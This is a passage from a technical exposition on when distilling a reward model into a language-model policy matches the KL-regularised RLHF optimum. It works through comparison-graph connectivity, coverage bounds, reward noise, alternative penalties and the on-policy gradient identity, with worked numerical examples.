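The third row is the RLHF optimum. The first and last rows are worse than the untrained reference policy, whose $J$ is 0.7. The loss does not distinguish between the rows, so the starting point and how the network generalises from A and B determine where C ends up.

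Fisch and colleagues find the same freedom when they analyse a single preference pair. For any fixed probability of the preferred response, they derive a matching probability for the dispreferred response.

### Enough comparisons to link all the responses

Comparing every pair is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the data include comparisons of A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Zero loss makes B 1.631 times as likely as A, and C $\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}e=1.812$ times as likely as B. Because the probabilities must add up to one, these ratios give (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Comparing A with C is unnecessary because the difference between them is the sum of the other two differences.

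In general, the responses to each prompt form a graph, with a point for every response and a line between any two that $\rho$ compares. At zero loss, the two ends of every line have the same residual $r(x,y)-\hat r_\pi(x,y)$, so the residual is constant along any path. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path joins any two responses, the residual is constant over all responses and the last step of the proof applies. With $n$ responses, $n-1$ pairs are enough if they connect the graph, instead of all $n(n-1)/2$.

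If the graph falls into separate pieces $C_1,\dots,C_m$, each piece has its own constant. The zero-loss policies are then exactly those of the form

$$\pi(y\mid x)=w_k\,\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(C_k\mid x)}\quad\text{for }y\in C_k,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

The proportions within each piece are right, but the weights $w_k$ of the pieces are not determined. Given the other conditions, connectedness is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. In the table above, the pieces are {A, B} and {C}.

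*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses the same property of comparison graphs for a different purpose and also counts the comparisons in real data. In HelpSteer2, one of NVIDIA's preference datasets, 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts had only one distinct pair of responses. In its successor, HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts did. The graph for such a prompt has one line joining two responses, and every other possible response is unconnected. Data like these are very far from meeting the theorem's conditions, so a policy trained on them can come close to the RLHF optimum only if the network generalises well.

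Sampling several responses per prompt links more of them, and once they are linked, further pairs still help. They do not move the zero-loss policy, but they limit how wrong a policy with a small loss can be. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a connectivity degree $\lambda$. It is the smallest possible ratio between the mean squared difference over the compared pairs and the variance over all the responses of interest. They use it to study how well a Bradley–Terry model recovers rewards from comparisons, but their definition also gives a bound for distillation. For one prompt,

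$$\operatorname{Var}_y\big[r(x,y)-\hat r_\pi(x,y)\big]\le\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}}{\lambda}.$$

If the graph is disconnected, $\lambda$ is zero and there is no bound. For eight responses linked in a chain, the same loss allows up to 13 times as much variance in the residuals as when all 28 pairs are present. For 100 responses the factor is about 2,000, because small errors can accumulate along the chain. In synthetic experiments with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that low connectivity reliably coincided with poor ranking accuracy, although high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

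Adding pairs doesn't change the distillation optimum, because each target is the difference between two responses' scores, so the targets are always consistent with one another. IPO uses the same target for every pair, so adding pairs can change its optimum. Suppose the target is 1, and the data record that $y_2$ beats $y_1$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$. The best fit puts $y_3$ two units above $y_1$. If the data also record that $y_3$ beats $y_1$, the gap shrinks to 4/3. Fisch and colleagues point out that this is backwards, since the new comparison should make it more certain that $y_3$ is better.

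They also describe IPO as a special case of their theorem, in which the winner of a labelled pair has reward 1 and the loser 0. That reading works only if no response wins one comparison and loses another. In the chain just described, $y_2$ would need both rewards, but each response must have one fixed score. A judge that scores pairs rather than single responses can produce the same kind of inconsistency.

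### Responses the reference policy never gives

Suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of exactly zero. The loss is then undefined for any pair that includes C, because calculating C's implicit reward would require dividing by zero. If no pair includes C, the loss is defined, but a policy that minimises it may give C any probability, whereas the optimal RLHF policy gives it zero. The theorem holds for the remaining responses if we exclude all responses with zero reference probability from the pairs and consider only policies that also give them zero probability.

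A language model that computes its probabilities with a softmax gives every text some positive probability, so the condition holds in principle, but the probability can be so small that the response never appears in practice. If one response has a reference probability $10^{50}$ times smaller than another's, then at $\beta=0.1$ its reward must be higher by $0.1\times\log 10^{50}\approx 11.5$ for the two to be equally likely under the optimal policy. Pairs drawn from the reference policy would formally cover such a response, but no real sample would contain it.

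### Infinite and noisy rewards

A designer might want to ban certain responses by giving them a reward of minus infinity. The RLHF optimum then gives them probability zero, but the distillation loss does not work because the target differences are infinite. A large finite penalty keeps the loss finite and leads to almost the same policy.

If responses can be arbitrarily long, an optimal policy may not exist even when every reward is finite. Suppose the $n$-th response has reference probability $2^{-n}$ and reward $n$. At $\beta=1$ the terms of $Z(x)$ are $(e/2)^n$, which grow, so the sum is infinite and no RLHF optimum exists. No policy reaches zero loss either, since its probabilities would have to grow in the same way. At $\beta=2$ the sum converges and both policies exist. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) avoids such cases by assuming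 a finite set of responses and a bounded reward. Practical systems limit response length, which makes the set finite.

The requirement that rewards be deterministic is stronger than the squared loss needs. Let $\Delta$ be the average reward difference for a pair, $\xi$ a random error with mean zero and finite variance, and $a$ the implicit-reward difference. If the error is drawn afresh each time,

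$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta+\xi-a)^2\big]=(\Delta-a)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\xi).$$

The noise adds a constant to the loss. The minimum loss is no longer zero, but it still occurs at $a=\Delta$. The RLHF objective also depends only on the average reward, so both methods still have the same optimum.

This is not true for the Bernoulli distance that Sun and colleagues use in RPO. Its minimum is where $\sigma(a)$ equals the average of $\sigma(b)$, and because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, this $a$ generally differs from the average of $b$. If the noisy target $b$ is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, its mean is 2, but the best fit is $a=1.05$.

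Errors that stay the same do not average out under either distance. When each response has one stored score, as in offline training, any error in that score becomes part of the reward. At $\beta=0.1$, scoring a response one point too high multiplies its probability relative to the other responses by about 22,000. Reinforcement learning on the same fixed scores has the same optimum, so it has the same error.

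### What the theorem covers

The theorem holds for any pair distribution that satisfies the coverage condition, even if some pairs are far more common than others. The penalty strength can be any positive number, as long as the loss and the RLHF objective use the same value. The reward does not have to come from a Bradley–Terry model.

The choice of $\rho$ still matters, because the theorem concerns only the exact minimum. Suppose 99.9% of the pairs in the example compare A with B and only 0.1% involve C. The graph is connected, so the zero-loss policy is unique. But the policy in the last row of the table, which answers C 99% of the time, now has a loss of only about 0.02. The reference policy has a much better $J$ (0.7 against 0.445), but its loss is about 1. So a small loss doesn't guarantee a near-optimal $J$.

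The theorem also does not imply that the two methods pass through the same policies during training, so they can produce quite different models if both stop early. And if a network cannot represent the RLHF optimum, the representable policy with the lowest loss may not be the one with the highest $J$.

The result is also conditional on the reward. A policy that reaches zero loss has matched the reward model exactly, including its mistakes, so zero loss does not establish how well people would like the responses.

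### Other distances and other penalties

The proof uses only the fact that the squared distance is zero when the two differences agree and positive otherwise. Any other distance with this property gives the same optimum under the same conditions. The losses of Sun and colleagues for groups of $K$ responses fix all the differences within a group at once, so every pair of responses in a group is linked in the graph. Any two groups for the same prompt must then be connected, either by sharing at least one response or through a chain of overlapping groups.

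The penalty can change as well. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* solves the problem in which the policy pays a weighted average of KL penalties, one for each of several reference policies, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\prod_i\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the familiar formula with a geometric mean of the reference policies. Distillation needs no new theory for this case. The average $\sum_i\alpha_i\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}$ takes the place of $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the normalising constant cancels as before. But every reference policy now has to give every response a positive probability, because a single zero makes the product zero.

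Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, treat a whole family of penalties, the Bregman divergences. Each is built from a convex function $\psi$ and measures how far $\psi(\pi)$ lies above the tangent to $\psi$ at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The KL divergence is the case $\psi(\pi)=\sum_y\pi\log\pi$. Define

$$h_\pi(x,y)=\nabla\psi(\pi)_y-\nabla\psi(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})_y,$$

which for the KL divergence is the usual $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero gives

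$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\lambda(x),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ comes from the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it disappears from differences, exactly as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did.

Their Theorem 8.3 applies this to preference labels. It takes a loss $\Phi$ on the difference $\beta(h_\pi(x,y_w)-h_\pi(x,y_l))$ and assumes that people prefer one response to another with probability $e^{-\Phi(u)}$, where $u$ is the reward difference. Under that assumption, minimising the loss gives the optimum of the penalised objective. For this to be a model of choice, $e^{-\Phi(u)}$ and $e^{-\Phi(-u)}$ must add up to one. DPO's logistic loss satisfies this condition, but IPO's squared loss does not.

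With scores instead of labels, no model of choice is necessary. One can regress the reward differences on the differences in $\beta h_\pi$, and the optimal policy has zero loss. This optimum is unique if $h_\pi(x,y)$ depends only on the probability of $y$ and rises with it, as it does for KL divergence, because adding a positive constant to every $h_\pi$ would raise all the probabilities, and they would no longer add up to one.

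The proof sets every derivative to zero, which is valid only if the optimum gives every response a positive probability. The KL penalty ensures this, but other penalties may not. One example is half the squared Euclidean distance, $\psi(\pi)=\tfrac12\sum_y\pi^2$, for which $h_\pi=\pi-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At $\beta=10$ the optimum in the three-response example is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the regression finds it. At $\beta=1$ the optimum is (0, 0.05, 0.95). The probability of A would have to be negative to match its reward difference, so the loss can't reach zero, and the policy that minimizes it depends on the choice of pairs. The regression happens to find the optimum when all three pairs are weighted equally, but with only A–B and B–C, which would be enough under the KL penalty, it gives (0, 0.2, 0.8).

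## Limited data and limited models: where the match is approximate

The equivalence theorem describes a policy with zero loss on every possible pair. No real training run achieves this, because a network can represent only some distributions, a dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and training stops after a limited number of steps. When some loss remains, the distillation loss and the RLHF objective can rank the same policies differently.

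### Two ways of weighing the remaining error

Let $u(x,y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi^*(y\mid x)\big)$ be the log-ratio between a policy and the RLHF optimum. The policy's shortfall in $J$ is $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, calls KL-regularized regret. In terms of $u$, the shortfall and the distillation loss are

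$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u(x,y)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[(u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2))^2\big].$$

RLHF weights the log-ratio of each response by how often the policy gives that response. Distillation squares the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in a pair and weights it by how often the pair appears in the data. Suppose $\pi^*$ gives some response a probability of 0.001, the trained policy gives it 0.000001, and the other responses keep their correct proportions. The KL divergence is only about 0.001, but the squared log-ratio is about 48. If many pairs include this response, it can dominate the distillation loss while hardly affecting $J$. Conversely, an error on a response that the policy gives often but the data rarely include can affect $J$ much more than the distillation loss.

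For a worked case, take a prompt with three responses, a uniform reference policy, rewards 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The RLHF optimum is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Suppose that the network cannot tell the last two responses apart and always gives them the same probability. A single parameter $\theta$, the log-odds of the first response over either of the others, then describes every available policy:

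$$\pi_\theta=\frac{(e^\theta,\,1,\,1)}{e^\theta+2}.$$

Let $p$ be the probability of the first response. The expected reward is $2p+\tfrac12(1-p)$, and the derivative of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1.5-\theta$. The best available policy for RLHF therefore has $\theta=1.5$, which gives the first response a probability of 0.691.

In the distillation loss, the implicit-reward difference is $\theta$ for both first–second and first–third response pairs, but their targets are 1 and 2, so no value of $\theta$ fits both. If first–second pairs are three times as frequent as first–third pairs, the loss is $\tfrac34(1-\theta)^2+\tfrac14(2-\theta)^2$. It is minimized at the weighted average of the targets, $\theta=1.25$, which gives the first response a probability of 0.636. Including second–third pairs would only add a constant to the loss, because their implicit-reward difference is always zero.

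| Share of first–second pairs | $\theta$ | Probability of the first response | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.576 | 1.241 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 0.636 | 1.263 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.691 | 1.270 |
| 0% | 2 | 0.787 | 1.247 |

Every row improves on the untrained reference policy, which has $J=1$, but the pair distribution now affects the result. When three quarters of the pairs compare the first and second responses, the policy that is best for RLHF has a loss of 0.25, against 0.1875 for the policy at $\theta=1.25$. More pairs from the same source would not change this, even if there were infinitely many. The two methods agree at an even split because the restricted policy produces the second and third responses equally often. Pairs drawn from the policy itself would have the same even split, which is one argument for on-policy sampling.

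### Coverage bounds

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited coverage and the mismatch between the data and the target policy among the fundamental challenges of offline reinforcement learning. Distillation on a fixed set of pairs faces both. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that depends explicitly on coverage. The paper states the bound for DPO, but the proof uses only the squared error in reward differences. Distillation minimises this same quantity, so the bound also applies to distillation.

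Suppose $\rho$ draws both responses in a pair independently from a distribution $\mu$, and neither $\pi^*$ nor the trained policy gives any response more than $C$ times its probability under $\mu$. For each pair, let $d$ be the difference in reward minus the difference in implicit reward.

1. Draw $y_1$ from $\pi^*$ and $y_2$ from $\pi$. The average of $d$ is then $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$. This is at least as large as the shortfall in $J$.
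2. An average is never larger than the square root of the average square.
3. Drawing both responses from $\mu$ instead changes the average square by a factor of at most $C^2$.

Together these give

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le C\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}}.$$

For distillation, $J$ uses the reward model's scores, and the loss is averaged over the whole pair distribution. This average can be much larger than the average over the training pairs. In the original version, the reward is the unknown reward behind people's choices, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the error of DPO's implicit reward replaces the loss.

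The bound is correct but often too loose to use. If the optimum gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the data source gives it one in a million, $C$ is 500,000. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.1, the loss would have to be below $4\times10^{-14}$. Song and colleagues require the ratio condition to hold for every policy, an assumption they call global coverage. One such policy always gives the response that is least likely under the data source, so $C$ must be at least one over that response's probability. For the 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues, $C$ would exceed $10^{112}$.

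They also prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. The trained policy lowers the implicit rewards of both by the same small amount and moves the freed probability to the third. Because the third has zero reference probability, the KL penalty is infinite and $J=-\infty$, yet the policy's distillation loss is exactly zero. With a softmax network, the penalty is finite but can still be large.

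For RLHF, Song and colleagues need only a weaker condition. They assume that the learned reward stays between $-R'$ and $R'$ and that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for it. This optimum has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy, so the ratio condition has to hold only for policies within that distance. The shortfall under the true reward is then at most a constant times $C'\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C'$ is the largest ratio within that distance and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. The distillation target lies within the same distance, but a policy with a small offline loss can lie far outside it. The ratio can still be very large under the weaker condition. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the RLHF optimum can make a response up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as it is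 under the reference policy.

In a summarisation experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO ended with a KL divergence of 69 from the reference policy. When Song and colleagues added a KL penalty measured on text that the model generated during training, the divergence fell to 49, and the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the human-written ones rose from 44% to 50.5%. The penalty needs no reward scores, so one could also add it to the distillation loss, though this would require generating text during training.

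### Coverage through generalisation

Density ratios are computed separately for each response, but training a network on some responses also changes its probabilities for others. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, use a definition of coverage that accounts for this. They divide the mean squared error in log-probabilities on responses from the optimal policy by the same error on the data. The coverage constant is the largest value of this ratio over all policies that the network can represent.

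This constant can be small even when an important response never appears in the data. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta=1$. If the network can only multiply these probabilities by $1$, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$ before normalising, training on pairs of A and B alone gives $\theta=1$, which is the RLHF optimum for all three responses. The squared error on A and C is always four times the squared error on A and B, so reducing one reduces the other. Training also lowers the probabilities of A and B, which are in the data, and raises the probability of C, which is not. Song and colleagues describe the same behaviour for DPO with a linear model and note that it can be desirable.

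This extrapolation to C is desirable only if the assumption built into the network is right. If C really had a reward of 0, its optimal probability would be 0.132, but fitting the policy to A and B would still give C a probability of 0.529. Restricting the class of policies can therefore compensate for missing pairs or lead to wrong extrapolation, and the loss on the available pairs is zero in both cases.

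Agarwal and colleagues bound $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy that minimises their loss. The bound grows with the coverage constant and the square root of the excess loss, and it shrinks as the curvature of the loss increases. It requires bounded log-probabilities and a single policy in the class that is optimal for every pair separately. The example with tied responses violates this last condition, which is why its answer depends on the pair distribution. The theorem covers binary labels but not scores.

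Its point about curvature is still useful for distillation. A squared loss has the same curvature at every reward difference, while the curvature of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 at a difference of zero to 0.000045 at a difference of 10, so labels carry little information about the exact size of a large gap. The Bernoulli distance in RPO has the same weakness even with exact scores. In Agarwal and colleagues' own summarisation experiments, IPO's squared loss did better than DPO's logistic loss.

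A bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ doesn't guarantee a good $J$ without a further condition, because the RLHF shortfall is determined by the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Suppose a policy follows $\pi^*$ 99% of the time and otherwise gives a nonsensical response whose probability under $\pi^*$ is $10^{-50}$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ is only about 0.01, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is about 1.1.

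### Why the KL penalty does not prevent over-optimisation

The KL penalty should keep the policy near responses on which the reward model is reliable. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that it is too weak for this when the preference data are fixed. They measure how well the reference policy covers another policy by

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

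averaged over prompts. The error of a reward model on the policy's outputs can grow with this ratio, while the KL divergence contains only its logarithm. If a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that is a million times rarer under the reference policy, this adds 0.14 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to $C^\pi$.

The paper's example has four responses and $n$ labelled pairs. With $n=1{,}000$, the reference policy gives a safe response half of the time, two rare responses 0.05% of the time each, and a bad response the rest of the time. People value the safe response at 0.5, the first rare response at 1, and the other two at 0. The reward model can represent only this reward and a second one that swaps the scores of the two rare responses. In about 14% of datasets, neither rare response appears, so both rewards fit the labels equally well. If training picks the wrong reward, the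 RLHF optimum at $\beta=0.05$ gives 96% of its probability to the rare response that people value at 0. The resulting policy has a true expected reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy.

This result does not depend on how training finds the optimum. Reinforcement learning and distillation both approximate this optimum, so the better either method works, the closer the trained policy is to the bad policy.

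Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z+\log z$ and clips extreme differences. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the KL penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to $e^{R/\beta}$, while the new penalty limits that factor to about $1+R/\beta$. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. In the example with the wrong reward and $\beta=0.05$, the new optimum gives the worthless response a probability of 0.5% and the safe one more than 99%.

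A larger $\beta$ would also make the KL penalty work in this case. At $\beta=0.15$, the RLHF optimum gives the safe response a probability of 94%. However, Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that in general no choice of $\beta$ makes DPO match their method.

They prove the following guarantee. Let $G$ be the true expected reward without any penalty, and $\pi'$ any policy to compare with. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constant factors,

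$$G(\pi')-G(\hat\pi)\lesssim V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta C^{\pi'}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $V$ limits the modified implicit-reward differences. The bound assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs come from the reference policy, and the class contains the optimum of the new objective. It depends on the coverage of $\pi'$ but not of other policies, so their poor coverage does not weaken the guarantee relative to a well-covered $\pi'$. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already proved a similar guarantee for a pessimistic method, along with lower bounds showing that the coverage condition is necessary, but Song and colleagues consider that method computationally intractable for language models.

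The theorem covers learning from labels, not distillation, but the same penalty would work with scores if one regressed reward differences on $\beta$ times the differences in $z+\log z$. This function increases with the probability, and its logarithm keeps every probability positive, so the equivalence proof still holds when the new objective replaces RLHF's. Huang and colleagues also give a guarantee for the two-stage version, which trains a reward model and then optimises the policy with a chi-squared penalty. They did not analyse a regression for the second stage, so its fitting error would need a separate bound.

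### How many pairs are enough

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) contains a finite-sample bound for a close relative of reward-model distillation, called preference distillation. The setting has no reference policy in the preference model. It assumes a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ for which

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi^\dagger(y_1\mid x)^\gamma}{\pi^\dagger(y_1\mid x)^\gamma+\pi^\dagger(y_2\mid x)^\gamma}.$$

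This makes $\gamma\log\pi^\dagger$ the reward, and $\pi^\dagger$ the RLHF optimum for a uniform reference policy and $\beta=\gamma$. A reward model learns from $n$ labelled pairs, and the policy then learns to match its preference probabilities under the Bernoulli distance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\dagger\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]\lesssim\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

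where $C_\Pi$ is a coverage constant of the kind that Agarwal and colleagues use. The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ is finite and contains both the target and every policy that the reward model can express. It also requires all log-probabilities to lie within a fixed distance $R$ of their average.

The proof treats the two stages separately. The class contains a policy that matches the reward model exactly, so the distillation loss on the training pairs can reach zero. If two policies have preference probabilities that differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on average, the chance that they agree on all $n$ random pairs is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A union bound over all policies then gives an average error of about $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This step uses only the exact fit, so it also works for the squared distillation loss. Because the labels are noisy, the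 reward model's error needs a separate statistical bound, which shrinks at the same rate.

The rate improves on the $1/\sqrt n$ that follows from the argument of Agarwal and colleagues, who bound an average log-ratio by its root mean square. Because probabilities add up to one, small positive and negative errors nearly cancel in the average, so the KL divergence is of the order of the squared errors. If the log-ratios are off by about 0.01, the divergence is about 0.00005, whereas the root mean square is about 0.01.

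For real networks the constants are enormous. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, and the counting argument gives no useful limit below roughly 20 billion pairs. The hidden constants also grow exponentially with $R$. Converting the result into a bound on the reverse divergence, which is the one that matters for $J$, adds another factor of about 32,000 at $R=1$, and the log-probabilities of whole responses vary by far more than 1. The theorem shows how the error shrinks with more data, but it can't be used to choose a dataset size.

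A second version of the bound lets the distillation pairs come from a stronger model than the one that produced the labelled pairs. Fitting the policy then depends on the stronger model's coverage constant, which can be much smaller. *Beyond RLHF* also analyses reinforcement learning against the same reward model, with an added entropy term. In that bound, coverage affects only the reward model's error, whereas distillation also has a coverage constant in the policy stage because it fits the policy on pairs from a fixed source.

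The coverage of the preference labels limits every method. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound, depending on coverage and dimension, for any method that learns only from a fixed set of labelled pairs. The bound therefore also applies to reinforcement learning against a reward model trained once on such pairs, because generating more text adds no information about what people prefer.

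The precision needed depends on the use. Kang proves that when a learned reward is used to pick the single best response, the expected loss from choosing the wrong one shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. The guarantee for recovering the full optimal distribution is of order $1/n$. The faster rate assumes that the best response beats every alternative by a fixed margin, which is doubtful for text, where many good answers differ by a word. But the distinction still applies to the tied-response example, where all four policies in the table have the same most likely response and differ only when sampled.

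### Which pairs to compare

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating many responses per prompt and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators, since labels cost much more than generated text. They choose a probability distribution over the candidate pairs before seeing any labels, train with DPO, and judge the choice by the final policy's $J$. Their upper and lower bounds on the shortfall in $J$ match, and both depend on the chosen distribution through a single information matrix, which measures how well the comparisons determine the policy parameters that affect $J$. Using this matrix to select pairs required fewer labels than common rules of thumb in synthetic tests, on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data.

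A pair is informative in this sense if changing the parameters changes its implicit-reward difference. In the tied-response example, the second and third responses differ by one point of reward, but their implicit-reward difference is always zero, so training on this pair does not change the policy.

The results apply to DPO, where each label is a noisy observation and a good choice of pairs reduces the effect of the noise. Distillation uses two sets of pairs. The labelled pairs determine how good the reward model is, so the argument for selecting them carefully is much the same. The scored pairs have no label noise, and if the policy class contains the RLHF optimum, any set of pairs that connects the responses has the same minimiser. Dropping some of the pairs among $K$ scored responses also saves little computation, because the policy evaluates each response only once. The useful decisions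 are therefore which responses to generate and how to weight them. If the class does not contain the optimum, the weights determine which errors remain.

### Four sources of error, and one that both methods share

Coverage, the model class, finite samples and incomplete optimisation can each prevent a distilled policy from reaching the RLHF optimum. The tied-response example can show all four together. Suppose the data source still produces first–second pairs three times as often as first–third pairs. Seven of the eight pairs in the training set are first–second, which happens in 27% of samples of this size. Training takes five gradient steps from the reference policy with a step size of 0.1.

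| Policy | $\theta$ | $J$ | Source of the latest loss in $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | none | 1.309 | |
| Best policy with tied responses | 1.5 | 1.270 | Model class |
| Best fit to the pair distribution | 1.25 | 1.263 | Coverage |
| Best fit to the eight pairs | 1.125 | 1.254 | Finite sample |
| Policy after five steps | 0.756 | 1.203 | Optimisation |

The errors have different remedies. Collecting more pairs from the same source only brings $\theta$ back to 1.25. Reweighting the pairs, or drawing them from the policy, brings it to 1.5. A network that can distinguish the last two responses removes the first two errors, because it can fit every pair regardless of the weights. The errors can also cancel. For example, a sample with four pairs of each kind would give $\theta=1.5$, because the finite-sample error would offset the coverage error.

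Optimisation error is the largest source of error in this example, and longer training would remove it. When every response has its own logit, the distillation loss is quadratic in the logits, so gradient descent has no bad local minima. Gradient descent can still be slow, because a response that appears in one pair in a thousand contributes very little to each gradient. This analysis does not apply to a language model, because it shares its parameters across responses and tokens.

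Reinforcement learning has similar forms of most of these errors, because it trains a network with the same limits and is also affected by sampling and early stopping. Unlike distillation, it does not depend on a fixed distribution of pairs when it fits the policy.

All the values of $J$ in the table depend on the reward model's scores. Fisch and colleagues stress that distillation needs a reliable reward model, which must still be learned from noisy preferences. Suppose the reward model scores the first response at 2, but people actually value it at 0. The true expected reward is then 0.154 for the best RLHF policy in the class, 0.182 for the distilled policy at $\theta=1.25$, 0.242 for the distilled policy that stopped after five steps, and 0.333 for the untrained reference policy. As long as the network ties the last two responses, removing the optimisation, finite-sample and coverage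 errors lowers the true expected reward. Removing the model-class error as well gives the full RLHF optimum, whose true expected reward of 0.245 is still below the untrained policy's.

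## Drawing pairs from the model in training: the link to policy gradients

In the last section's tied-response example, the distilled policy matched the best available policy for RLHF when the pairs had the same mix of responses as the policy's own output. They matched because a gradient step on the distillation loss is a reinforcement learning step when the training program draws both responses of every pair from the current policy.

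### The gradient identity

As before, let $e(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat r_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ be the residual of a response. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent draws from some distribution $\mu$. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so for each prompt

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(e(x,y_1)-e(x,y_2))^2\big]=2\operatorname{Var}_{\mu}(e).$$

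Now hold $\mu$ fixed and differentiate. The reward does not depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla e=-\beta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and the derivative of a variance is twice a covariance:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=4\operatorname{Cov}_{\mu}(e,\nabla e)=-4\beta\operatorname{Cov}_{\mu}(e,\nabla\log\pi_\theta).$$

Let $\mu$ be the current policy, $\pi_\theta$. The score function $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ has mean zero under this policy, because $\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta=\nabla 1=0$. The covariance is therefore the mean of the product, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[e\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$.

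The RLHF objective for one prompt is the policy's average residual, $J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[e]$. By the product rule,

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[e\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta],$$

and the second term is again zero. Therefore

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}\Big|_{\mu=\pi_\theta}=-4\beta\,\nabla J.$$

In the three-response example with A, B and C at $\beta=1$, if each response has its own logit, the gradient of $J$ at the reference policy is $(-0.35,\,0.09,\,0.26)$. The gradient of the distillation loss on pairs drawn from the policy is $(1.40,\,-0.36,\,-1.04)$, which is $-4$ times the gradient of $J$. If the pairs were drawn uniformly from the three responses, the loss gradient would be $(1.33,\,0,\,-1.33)$, and the first step would leave B's logit unchanged. Both ways of drawing pairs still lead to the RLHF optimum here, because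 separate logits can represent it.

The derivation doesn't assume that the network can represent the optimum, so the identity holds for any policy class. In the tied-response example, where $p$ is the probability of the first response, the derivative of $J$ is $p(1-p)(1.5-\theta)$ and that of the on-policy loss is $-4p(1-p)(1.5-\theta)$. Both are zero at $\theta=1.5$. Drawing pairs from the model removes the coverage error described in the last section but not the model-class error.

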